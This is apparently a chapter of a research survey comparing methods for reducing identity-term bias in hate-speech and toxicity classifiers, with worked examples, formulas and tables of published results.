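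In a second study, another 208 people answered questions about emotions instead of traits. The pattern was the same, with support for harm at 50.6 and 42.0.

These results suggest that an animal slur works mainly as a strong expression of dislike. That fits the guidelines of Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, which treat dehumanisation as an extreme form of opposition. But the studies measured the effect on readers, so they do not show what people who write such slurs believe. The link between undesirability and harm is also a correlation, because Enock and Over changed the wording but did not directly change readers' opinion of the party.

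A defender of the older account could also question how Enock and Over sorted the traits. They classed "stupid", "inflexible", "uncultured", "unrefined" and "unsophisticated" as undesirable traits "shared with animals", and the slurs raised ratings for that category. Seeing people as stupid and unrefined is close to what Haslam means by animalistic dehumanisation. Enock and Over say that other measures might show dehumanisation where theirs did not.

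The parties in the studies were fictional, with no history, stereotypes or protected status, yet animal slurs still increased support for harming them. So comparing a group to animals has some effect of its own, which is what a label that carries over when the target is swapped assumes.

An animal comparison may have additional force when it targets a real group. Enock and Over note that different animals suggest different traits, such as stupidity for apes and dishonesty for snakes, and that existing stereotypes may change the effect. Comparing Black people to apes repeats a racist trope, unlike comparing a political party to apes. A yes-or-no label for dehumanisation could carry over between the two comparisons even if a severity score could not.

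### Limiting swaps to safe cases

Transitive labels only have to hold for the names and contexts that developers choose to combine, so developers can leave out cases where the label would not carry over. They can exclude slurs and loaded terms from the names, and use only protected groups if the label is for hate speech. They can also choose contexts whose meaning does not depend on the target, such as "Supporting [TARGET] is forbidden". Garg and colleagues took a similar precaution in one of their tests, using artificial sentences of the form "[NAME] is [ADJECTIVE]", where only the adjective determines whether the sentence is toxic.

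With real comments, they proposed relying mainly on swaps that start from a harmless text, because these can produce fewer wrong labels. For example, if a list has 50 group names and a trope attacks only one of those groups, a toxic comment using the trope against that group yields 49 swapped copies that are all wrongly labeled toxic, whereas a harmless comment using the same words about another group yields 49 copies of which only one is wrongly labeled harmless.

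The rule still allows some errors. A harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic if a program changes the phrase to "white power". A more serious problem is that a network may apply what it learns from swaps that preserve the label to swaps that may not. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, hoping that it would still treat group names differently in toxic ones. They then measured how much its scores for toxic comments changed when they swapped the group name.

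| Training method | Average change in score when the name changes (toxic comments) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.241 |
| Swapped copies added to the training data | 0.155 |
| Penalty on harmless comments only | 0.029 |
| Penalty on all comments | 0.010 |

Limiting the penalty to harmless comments made little difference, because the network had learned to represent the names as nearly the same word and used those representations in every comment. Adding swapped copies, which is closer to the SIFT researchers' method, had a milder effect. The average does not show whether the differences that survived were the justified ones. To preserve those, developers would probably need to keep plenty of correctly labelled slurs and tropes in the training data alongside the templates.

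Someone also has to decide which contexts are safe, and language models are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. The test by Wang and colleagues contains 2,000 pairs of offensive phrases. Half of the pairs are more harmful to one group than to the other, and the rest are equally harmful to both. When the researchers told models from 2024 to avoid bias, the models usually got worse at recognising the unequal pairs.

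Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models decide whether the difference between the groups mattered before answering the question. This two-step method was the best at recognising unequal cases in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

However, the models often got the first step badly wrong. The difference mattered in 50% of the pairs of offensive phrases, but GLM-5.1 classified it as mattering in all of them and Kimi-K2.6 in 98.9%. GPT-5.6-Luna did so in only 32.6%, so it must have missed at least a third of the unequal pairs. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, because the models had to choose between the principles of "liberty" and "difference", terms from the philosopher John Rawls. But when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct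 answer to the first step, the models' final answers on these phrases hardly improved.

For now, people have to check the templates. This is manageable when a template's meaning does not depend on the group named. For example, 40 such templates and 50 names produce 2,000 sentences but need only 40 judgements. A template that contains a stereotype needs a separate judgement for every name, so swapping names saves little of the labelling work.

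## What do the other debiasing methods change, and what do they cost?

Target swaps and norm-based templates add new sentences to the training data, as did the harmless Wikipedia passages that Dixon and colleagues used. Developers can also change how much each existing text counts in training, edit the texts, correct their labels, or restrict how the model uses group names. All of these methods have reduced some errors in published tests, but many have increased others.

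### Giving some comments more weight

In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic, a group's name occurs in 30 toxic comments and 20 harmless ones. A developer can make the 20 harmless comments count for more during training and the 30 toxic ones count for less, instead of finding 250 more harmless comments that contain the name. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) derived the required weights in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*.

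They treat the dataset as an unfair sample from an ideal collection of texts. Let $x$ be a text, $y$ its label and $z$ the identity terms in it. $Q$ stands for probabilities in the ideal collection and $P$ for probabilities in the dataset. The central assumption is that in the ideal collection, identity terms carry no information about the label:

$$Q(y \mid z) = Q(y).$$

Only some texts from the ideal collection enter the dataset ($S = 1$). Zhang, Bai and colleagues assume that a text's chance of entering depends only on its label and its identity terms, and is never zero. They also assume that selection leaves the frequency of each identity term unchanged, so that $Q(S=1 \mid z) = Q(S=1)$.

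To undo the selection, each text needs a weight equal to its probability in the ideal collection divided by its probability in the dataset. By Bayes' rule and the assumption about what selection depends on,

$$w = \frac{Q(x,y,z)}{P(x,y,z)} = \frac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1 \mid x,y,z)} = \frac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1 \mid y,z)}.$$

Nobody can observe these selection probabilities, but the dataset does reveal how often comments with a given name are toxic. Bayes' rule connects the two:

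$$P(y \mid z) = \frac{Q(S=1 \mid y,z)\,Q(y \mid z)}{Q(S=1 \mid z)} = \frac{Q(S=1 \mid y,z)\,Q(y)}{Q(S=1)}.$$

Rearranging this gives the weight in a form that a developer can calculate:

$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y \mid z)}.$$

If the overall toxicity rate stays at 10%, each toxic comment with the name gets a weight of $0.1/0.6 = 1/6$, and each harmless one gets $0.9/0.4 = 2.25$. The 30 toxic comments then count as 5 and the 20 harmless ones as 45, so the name no longer predicts toxicity.

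The effect on training is easy to see in the simple classifier with one weight per word. Without weighting, the first round of training pushed the name's weight up by 25 units. With weighting, the push is

$$30 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.9 - 20 \times 2.25 \times 0.1 = 0.$$

The push on "pest", which occurs in two of the toxic comments, falls from 1.8 to 0.3. The classifier can now learn from the context without interference from the name, but it learns more slowly because each attack on the group has a sixth of its previous weight.

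Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the weights on three datasets, using neural networks that predate BERT. They measured differences between groups on template sentences, as Dixon and colleagues had. The totals for the Wikipedia comments are averages per network, so they are a tenth of those given earlier.

| Dataset | Training | AUC on ordinary texts | Differences in false positives | Differences in false negatives |
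|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,097 tweets labelled for sexism | No correction | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | Gender-swapped copies added | 0.911 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Weights | 0.897 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 159,686 Wikipedia comments | No correction | 0.960 | 7.41 | 3.67 |
| | Harmless texts added | 0.959 | 5.29 | 3.07 |
| | Weights | 0.956 | 4.80 | 2.49 |
| 1.8 million Civil Comments | No correction | 0.928 | 3.09 | 3.32 |
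| | Harmless texts added | 0.928 | 0.18 | 3.11 |
| | Weights | 0.922 | 0.09 | 2.54 |

On the Wikipedia comments, weighting reduced the differences in false positives by 35% without new data, compared with 29% for the added texts. On the Civil Comments, it almost eliminated them, though the improvement in false negatives was not statistically significant. Weighting also slightly lowered AUC on ordinary texts, most of all on the tweets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute that drop to the test tweets, which contain the same link between names and labels as the training tweets.

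Small differences between groups do not prove that a classifier works. Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out that one that gave every sentence the same label would have none. On the tweets, the networks trained with gender-swapped copies had the smallest differences but ranked the template sentences worst, with an AUC of 0.65. The weighted networks reached 0.69, which is still poor.

The assumptions limit what weighting can do. Zhang, Bai and colleagues explicitly ignore selection by topic, although Wiegand and colleagues found that choosing posts by topic had made "football" a sign of abuse. If the only harmless posts about [GROUP] in a dataset are news reports, weighting makes those reports count for more but cannot supply the missing everyday conversation. If the dataset has no harmless posts about the group, there are none to give more weight.

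Group DRO, a standard method in research on shortcuts, adjusts the weights on groups of comments during training instead of fixing them in advance. It gives more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes one way to group the Civil Comments data, by whether comments are toxic and whether they mention an identity. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), a Group DRO model classified 89.9% of Civil Comments correctly overall but only 69.0% in its worst group, a gap of about 21 points even though the method trains directly for the worst group.

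### Penalising the model for relying on a name

Weighting changes the evidence that a name provides. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the evidence as it was and penalised BERT for using it. Their method first needs a number for how much a name contributes to a prediction, which they obtained by sampling and occlusion:

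1. Take a post that contains a group's name, and mark a window of a few words around the name.
2. Have a language model fill the window with other plausible words, to produce several versions of the post.
3. For each version, calculate the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Then replace the name with blank padding and calculate the score again.
4. Average the drop in score over all the versions.

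In symbols, the importance of a name $w$ in a post $x$ is

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big],$$

where $s$ is the raw score, $x \setminus w$ is the post with the name blanked out, and the average runs over the sampled surroundings.

Suppose that three versions score 1.5, 2.0 and −0.2 with the name, and 0.3, 1.1 and −1.4 without it. The drops are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.2, so the importance of the name is 1.1. Kennedy and colleagues add the square of this number to the usual training penalty $\mathcal{L}'$ for every name on a list $N$:

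$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap N} \phi(w)^2.$$

The name in the example adds 0.12 to the penalty when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.21 when $\alpha = 1$. Training can reduce this extra penalty only by changing BERT's weights so that the name matters less.

The sampling step lets BERT keep using the group name where it is relevant. Blanking out [GROUP] in "[GROUP] are a pest" should lower the score, because the sentence then has no target. A penalty based on that sentence alone would make BERT less likely to combine the name with the hostile word. Averaging over many contexts mostly isolates the effect that the name has wherever it appears, which leaves BERT freer to learn such combinations.

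Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Their list of names for Gab consisted of 25 identity words that a simpler classifier relied on heavily. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those words and assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations. The table gives percentages averaged over ten training runs on the Gab data. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged.

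| Training | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | News articles correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Names deleted from all texts | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty without sampling, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Penalty with sampling, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty with sampling, $\alpha = 1$ | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

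The uncorrected model wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the news articles. The stronger penalty cut that to a tenth, about as much as deleting the names did, but deletion also lowered recall by almost seven points. The stronger penalty maintained recall but lowered precision, so a larger share of the model's flags on Gab were wrong. The weaker penalty didn't lower precision, but it achieved only about half the improvement on news. Its small gain in F1 is within the variation between runs.

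There was less to correct in the model trained on Stormfront, which left 92.3% of a smaller set of 5,000 news articles unflagged without the penalty. The stronger penalty raised this to 95.4%, while F1 fell from 55.4 to 55.0. The news test doesn't measure missed hate, because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 100%. On its own test set, the Stormfront model caught only about 54% of the hateful sentences, with or without the penalty.

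Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average importance on Gab before and after training with the penalty. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "homosexuality" 1,368. The words that rose into the top 20 included "infection", "poisoned" and "rotting", which suggests that BERT had begun to use the dehumanising comparisons around the names. But "stayed" and "alive" also entered the top 20, rising 5,606 and 1,013 places. Neither word has much to do with hate, so BERT may have replaced some of its reliance on group names with new accidental clues.

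### Removing information about identity

A stricter approach is to stop the model from representing which group a text mentions. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, attached four small classifiers to BERT. One predicted toxicity, and the other three predicted whether a comment mentioned any identity, which of five categories it belonged to (such as religion), and which of 24 identities it was (such as Muslim).

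In ordinary training, each small classifier's errors would push BERT to represent the information that the classifier needs. Schäfer and colleagues could reverse that push, so that BERT changed in whatever direction made the guess worse. The small classifier keeps trying to guess the identity while BERT learns to withhold it, which is why the method is called adversarial. BERT's weights $\theta$ change by

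$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial J_{\text{tox}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_1 \frac{\partial J_{\text{any}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_2 \frac{\partial J_{\text{category}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_3 \frac{\partial J_{\text{identity}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where each $J$ is one classifier's training penalty and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A positive $\lambda$ makes BERT unlearn that kind of information, and a negative one makes BERT learn it.

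A comment that attacks a group differs from one that attacks nobody in particular, so knowing that a target exists might help a classifier, but knowing whether the target is Muslim or Christian should not. Schäfer and colleagues therefore used separate settings to train some models to recognise that a comment mentioned an identity but forget which one. They trained on 100,000 of the Civil Comments and tested on about 43,000. All the figures below are F1 scores.

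| What BERT learned besides toxicity | Toxicity | Any identity mentioned | Which of 24 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| To forget the specific identity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| To recognise a mention but forget its category and identity | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| To recognise all three | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Forgetting identities barely reduced toxicity detection, whereas masking the words associated with each identity lowered the toxicity score to 0.55. But the results in the table also suggest that the compromise, a model trained to recognise mentions but forget identities, may have removed little identity information. It could still identify them slightly better than the model with no correction (0.08 against 0.07), because learning to spot mentions also taught it something about the identities. And a model trained to recognise all 24 identities detected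 toxicity just as well as the others. A classifier can hold information about a name without relying on it, so the amount of information it holds is an imperfect measure of how much it uses the shortcut.

To test the models on unfamiliar targets, Schäfer and colleagues retrained them without comments about religion. On comments about religion, F1 was 0.57 without a correction and between 0.57 and 0.59 with one. On other comments, the corrections lowered F1 by 0.01 to 0.07. The researchers concluded that forgetting specific identities helps a classifier generalise. They based this on gains of 0.01 or 0.02 from one training run per model. On nine other datasets, the corrected models did no better than the uncorrected one.

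The simplest way to keep identities out of a classifier is to fine-tune it on comments that don't mention them. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, fine-tuned one BERT model on 360,975 Civil Comments that hardly mentioned identities and another on the same number of mixed comments. Their overall AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.973 for the identity-free model and 0.970 for the mixed one, but the models differed on the group-level metrics that Borkan and colleagues devised. Each cell below gives the mixed model's figure first.

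| Group mentioned | Separating toxic from harmless comments about the group (subgroup AUC) | Avoiding false positives (BPSN AUC) | Avoiding false negatives (BNSP AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.93 |
| Black people | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Muslims | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Christians | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.94 |

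Bikkanur and Zorian concluded that a classifier must be trained on comments about groups to classify them well, and that removing all identity bias from the data can worsen results. For seven of the nine groups they tested, the identity-free model was worse at telling attacks on a group from harmless comments about it. However, it produced fewer false positives for most groups, and for the groups in the table, this improvement was at least as large as the increase in missed toxicity. A newspaper that mainly wants to stop silencing gay readers might therefore prefer this model, but a forum trying to protect them from abuse would not.

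They suggest that the identity-free model tended to label comments harmless partly because its training data contained 13 harmless comments for every toxic one, compared with 5 for the mixed model. But by their own counts, the ratio of 5 applies only to comments about groups, and the ratio for the mixed data as a whole was about 11.5. A shortage of toxic examples therefore explains less of the difference between the models than they thought. The main difference was that the identity-free model was trained on almost no abuse directed at groups.

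### Editing and generating text

Joshi and He's warning about edited examples concerned logical inference. Annotators in hate-speech research also edit texts just enough to reverse their labels, producing "counterfactually augmented data".

The words an annotator changes affect what a model learns from such a pair. An annotator can make "I can't stand [GROUP]" harmless by changing it to "I can't stand Mondays". This changes the label and removes the group name but keeps the hostile phrase, so the model learns that the name makes the sentence hateful. If the annotator writes "I adore [GROUP]" instead, the name stays and the attitude changes, so the model learns that the hostile phrase makes the sentence hateful.

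In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), Sen, Samory and colleagues trained BERT either on original texts alone or on a mix of original and edited texts. The edited texts made up about half of the mix for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The team then tested the models on tweets that contained identity or gendered words and on *HateCheck*, using only its sentences about women for sexism.

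| Test | Training | Macro F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | Original texts | 0.60 | 36% | 44% |
| | With edited texts | 0.65 | 43% | 24% |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | Original texts | 0.67 | 24% | 35% |
| | With edited texts | 0.88 | 8% | 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | Original texts | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| | With edited texts | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |
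| Sexism, *HateCheck* | Original texts | 0.49 | 32% | 57% |
| | With edited texts | 0.53 | 49% | 41% |

Training with edited texts raised F1 and reduced missed abuse in every test, but in three of the four it also made BERT flag more harmless texts. On a real platform, this trade-off can be worse than the F1 scores suggest. Suppose 1,000 tweets mention a group and 50 of them are hateful. At the rates in the top two rows, training with edited texts would catch 10 more hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 67 more harmless ones.

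The exception is hate speech on *HateCheck*, where false positives fell by two-thirds. Sen and colleagues found that the errors corrected by training on the edited texts included praise such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the edits in the hate-speech data changed words that express emotion, so BERT saw many pairs in which the attitude determined the label. Models trained only on edits to identity words and similar features produced the most false positives on *HateCheck*. Training on an equal mix of those edits and more general ones, such as added negations, reduced the false positives without lowering F1.

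Language models can now write the additional texts. *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2023) combines this approach with a causal diagram that separates two sources of the shortcut, the pretraining text and the hate-speech dataset.

They trained one BERT model on nine hate-speech datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each, to weaken the associations from pretraining. To correct an individual dataset, they found the words most strongly associated with hate, picked out the identity terms, and had GPT-3 write harmless sentences containing those terms. A new sentence went into the training data only if a majority of the models trained on the different datasets classified it as harmless. They also looked for suspicious sentence patterns. In one dataset, for instance, "Trump is" was a clue to hate, so they had GPT-3 paraphrase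 sentences to avoid the phrase.

Average macro F1 across the nine datasets was 75.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, 84.0 after training on all nine together and 86.4 with the generated sentences added. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the datasets. Deleting the associated words instead of adding sentences gave 85.3, about one point less.

They had a larger effect on a separate test of robustness, raising F1 from 82.5 to 88.5, while deletion lowered it to 79.0. But GPT-3 also wrote the harmless half of that test, so a model trained on GPT-3's harmless sentences might simply recognise their style. Better evidence comes from four harmless sentences about Jews, Black people and other groups that the uncorrected model had flagged. Masking the identity terms in them changed the uncorrected model's output probability by 0.76 on average and the corrected model's by 0.04. Four sentences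 are a very small sample, though, and Zhang, Chen and Yang chose them to illustrate errors their method fixes.

The voting step may also weaken the method, because the voting models learned from the same kinds of biased data. They are likely to reject harmless sentences that trigger the name shortcut, even though a new classifier would learn the most from them.

### Correcting the labels

All these methods treat the existing labels as correct. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods for debiasing a model against the alternative of changing the labels. The experiments used about 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, and a large version of RoBERTa.

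One method trains two models together. The weaker one predicts labels using only counts of listed words, including swear words and identity terms. The stronger one uses the whole tweet and learns mainly the patterns that the weaker one misses. The developers then discard the weaker model. The other methods train on only a third of the tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that shortcuts make them easy. Data maps sort tweets by how confidently a model predicts the correct label during training, so that developers can keep, for example, only the hard ones.

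| Training | F1 on all tweets | F1 on tweets naming a minority | Harmless tweets naming a minority that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no correction | 92.3 | 89.8 | 10.2% |
| Two models, using all the listed words | 86.9 | 85.5 | 11.2% |
| Random third | 92.2 | 89.5 | 9.3% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 91.9 | 90.2 | 11.3% |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 89.5 | 6.3% |
| Easiest third | 91.9 | 86.8 | 5.9% |

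Training two models together reduced the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 65% to 45%, but it lowered F1 by more than five points and did not help with harmless mentions of group names. Training on only the hardest third of the tweets worked much better, reducing false positives with no loss of overall accuracy.

In the easiest third, identity terms were more closely associated with toxicity than in the full dataset, yet the model trained on that third flagged the fewest harmless mentions of them. Its F1 on tweets naming a minority was lower, however, and if it flagged fewer harmless tweets, it must have missed more toxic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude more broadly that weakening an association in the data does not guarantee a less biased model.

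Zhou and colleagues' relabelling experiment concerned a different shortcut. Classifiers often treat features of African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as signs of toxicity. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from this dialect in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

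A model trained on the new labels flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in the dialect, compared with 16.8% for the uncorrected model and 13.7% for the model trained on the hardest third. Its overall F1 fell by 0.7 points. On unlabelled tweets whose authors had reported their race, the gap between the rates at which it flagged Black and white authors' tweets narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Training on the hardest third narrowed it to 5.3 points.

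These results support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that relabelling reduces dialect bias more than debiasing does, though on the first measure it beat the best alternative by only one point. The results do not show that relabelling would remove the name shortcut. Zhou and colleagues note that replacing one group with another changes whom a tweet is about, whereas rewriting it in another dialect is supposed to preserve its meaning. They also warn against using their automatic relabelling outside research, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

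Correct labels would not fix a lopsided sample either. In the worked example, a comment with the name is six times as likely as the average comment to be toxic even when every label is right. To correct for this, a developer would have to weight the comments, add harmless ones or limit the model's use of the name.

### How the methods compare now

Most of these studies tested their own method against one or two others, on different data and with different measures. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared many of the methods on Civil Comments, excluding comments with slurs. The table gives their results for BERT on comments about Black and white people. The second column is accuracy, and the third is the average change in predicted probability when they swapped the target group. The last two are differences in error rates between the two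 groups. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Change after a target swap | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.4 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Balanced numbers of toxic and harmless comments per group | 78.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Target-swapped copies added | 76.8 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
| Attention spread more evenly over words | 79.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
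| A causal method from 2023 | 78.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

No method improved every measure, and the results for gender and religion were just as mixed. With target swaps, the model's predictions barely changed when the group name did, as intended, but the difference in missed toxicity between the two groups almost doubled.

These findings are compatible because, as in the experiment by Garg and colleagues, a classifier that stops relying on a name may miss some attacks that the name had helped it catch, and miss more of them for one group than for the other. The method would therefore seem to succeed if a developer measured only target swaps, but to fail if they compared error rates on real comments. Balancing the data, which had worked for Dixon and colleagues on an older type of network, made BERT slightly more sensitive to the names of racial groups, though less sensitive to those of religious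 ones.

Penalties like the one Kennedy and colleagues proposed performed better. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tried several ways of calculating a name's importance and used each in the training penalty. Most greatly reduced the differences in false negatives between groups, with little or no loss of accuracy, and the gains were similar on a second dataset. Combining such a penalty with one of the older methods worked better than using either alone. However, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each measure of fairness, so a single model may not achieve all the reported gains at once.

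A penalty also makes the result harder to check, because a model can learn to make a name look unimportant by one measure while still relying on it. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that after they penalised attention to names, attention became a much poorer guide to which predictions were biased. Blanking out the name and measuring the change in score still worked well. The same concern applies to methods such as the one in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which trains BERT to attend to the words that human annotators marked as decisive. In one example, BERT's attention moved from "you", "go" and "back" to "hate" and "all", where a human reader would look, but this does not prove that the name has stopped affecting the score.

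Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues recommend choosing between finished models by swapping targets in a set of validation comments and directly measuring how much each model's output changes. In their tests, this took less computation than calculating the importance of names and more reliably identified the model least sensitive to swaps. No measure they tried on the validation comments predicted which model would have the most equal error rates.

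For larger language models, one method changes the prompt instead of retraining the model. Adding an instruction about fairness made Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, less sensitive to target swaps for race, gender and religion, without lowering its accuracy. The differences in false positives between religious groups shrank by more than three-quarters, but the differences in overall accuracy between those groups grew slightly. On comments about race, the model was right only 70% of the time, eight percentage points below the uncorrected BERT.

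## Do debiased classifiers recognise hostility towards groups they never saw?

A classifier can do well on familiar groups without having learned what hostility looks like. To check, researchers can remove every example about one group from the labelled data, train on the rest and test on the missing group. *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022) calls this design "Leave One Target Out", though it applied it to programs that write replies to hate speech, not to classifiers. It fine-tuned GPT-2 five times, leaving out a different group each time (Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women).

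In the simple models from earlier sections, a name that never occurs in training has a weight of zero, so if such a model flags "[GROUP] are a pest", it must be because of the context. A test on a rare group is weaker evidence, because a classifier can learn something about the group's name from even a few dozen labelled examples. Swapping the target group in a template can show that a name changes the verdict, as it did for 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates that *Same Sentence, Different Construct* gave to four large language models. But templates use the same wording for every group, so they cannot test whether a classifier recognises the particular ways in which people attack a new one.

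"Unseen" almost always means absent from the labelled data. BERT's pretraining text covered most sizeable groups, and some of what a model learns in pretraining can survive fine-tuning, as Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa. To tell whether debiasing helped, researchers need to compare the debiased classifier with an ordinary one that was also trained without the group. Few studies both hold out a group and make this comparison. Schäfer and colleagues did both for religion and found gains of at most 0.02, while Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues held out no group.

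### How much hostile language groups share

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, measured how badly classifiers without debiasing do on new target groups. They built a collection of texts for each of ten groups, drawing the hateful texts equally from the same four datasets so that differences between groups would not simply reflect differences between datasets. About 30% of the texts were hateful. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one collection at a time and tested it on the others.

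F1 for hateful texts was often above 70 out of 100 when the training and test texts were about the same group, and below 40 when they were about different groups. A program that flagged every text would score 46. A classifier that scores below 40 must miss more than 40% of the hateful texts, unless its flags are less accurate than random ones.

The type of group predicted much of the loss in performance. When Yoder and colleagues pooled the groups into race and ethnicity, religion, and gender and sexuality, F1 sometimes fell by almost half when a classifier trained on one type was tested on another. Classifiers trained on race or religion did worst on gender and sexuality. Those trained on race did better on religion, and vice versa, perhaps because attackers often conflate Muslims with Arabs and attack Jews in both religious and racial terms.

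Classifiers lost less performance when moved between marginalised and dominant groups than when moved between racial, religious and gender groups, even though some theorists argue that abuse of dominant groups is a different kind of speech because it doesn't call up a history of violence and oppression. The first comparison is somewhat lenient, since the marginalised and dominant sets both contained all three types of group. In a second test, removing hate against dominant groups improved classification on two of seven datasets, but so did removing hate against other groups that were about as common.

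Differences in vocabulary help explain the losses. Apart from group names and slurs, the words most typical of each collection included "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier trained only on antisemitic texts has no basis for connecting bathrooms with hostility. The name shortcut therefore cannot be the only problem, because a classifier that ignored names would still miss attacks whose wording was new to it. Target swaps don't supply that wording, because they reuse contexts already in the data.

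The labelled training data included almost no examples involving the test groups, though an attack on Chinese women would count towards both Asian people and women. DistilBERT's pretraining data almost certainly included text about all ten groups.

*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* reports a more hopeful result. It divided 100,000 English tweets equally among five subject areas and did the same for Turkish. Classifiers trained on other areas reached 96% of the performance of those trained on the area being tested. Larger and more even collections may explain some of the difference from the results of Yoder and colleagues, whose collections ranged from 1,816 training texts about Christians to 27,960 about women. However, Yoder and colleagues doubt that size mattered much, because groups with small and large collections often behaved alike.

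### Groups with only a few examples

Many groups do appear in the training data, but rarely. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT on a dataset that labels each text's target. The model was 78% accurate overall, but only 43% accurate on texts about gay men and 41% on texts about Black women. The training data had 217 texts about gay men and 144 about Black women, compared with 1,652 about women.

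The number of training texts explains only part of the differences in accuracy between groups. Accuracy was 86% for South Asians, with 274 training texts, but 66% for immigrants, with twice as many. Shah and colleagues also measured how many of the words most often used about each group were common in the rest of the data. Accuracy was often low where this overlap was low, as it was for Black women, but it was high for South Asians despite their low overlap.

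Their remedy makes BERT judge each word in context before it judges the text. "Woman" may be harmless in one sentence and part of an attack in another, so the model assigns every word one of the dataset's labels as its "hate sense". It works as follows:

1. BERT represents each word $x_i$ as a list of numbers, $E(x_i)$, that reflects the surrounding text. It represents the name of each label $c_j$ in the same way.
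2. The model gives the word the label whose representation is most similar: $s_i = \arg\max_j \cos\big(E(x_i), E(c_j)\big)$.
3. It adds the chosen label's representation to the word's own, and a final classifier uses the sums to label the text.

Training penalises the model when the most common sense among the words does not match the label of the whole text, and when the words have many different senses, so the individual words are not labelled.

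| Group | Training texts | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy with word senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 73% | 71% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 66% | 69% |
| South Asians | 274 | 86% | 82% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% | 57% |
| Black women | 144 | 41% | 59% |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 60% | 56% |
| Average over all 15 groups | | 71% | 74% |

The two worst results improved most, while overall accuracy fell by one point. But Shah and colleagues included any group with at least 25 test texts, and for a group of that size a gain of 18 points would be only four or five texts. The method also made results worse for Hispanic people, the group with the least training data. All of these groups appeared in the training data, though rarely, and their names were also in BERT's pretraining data.

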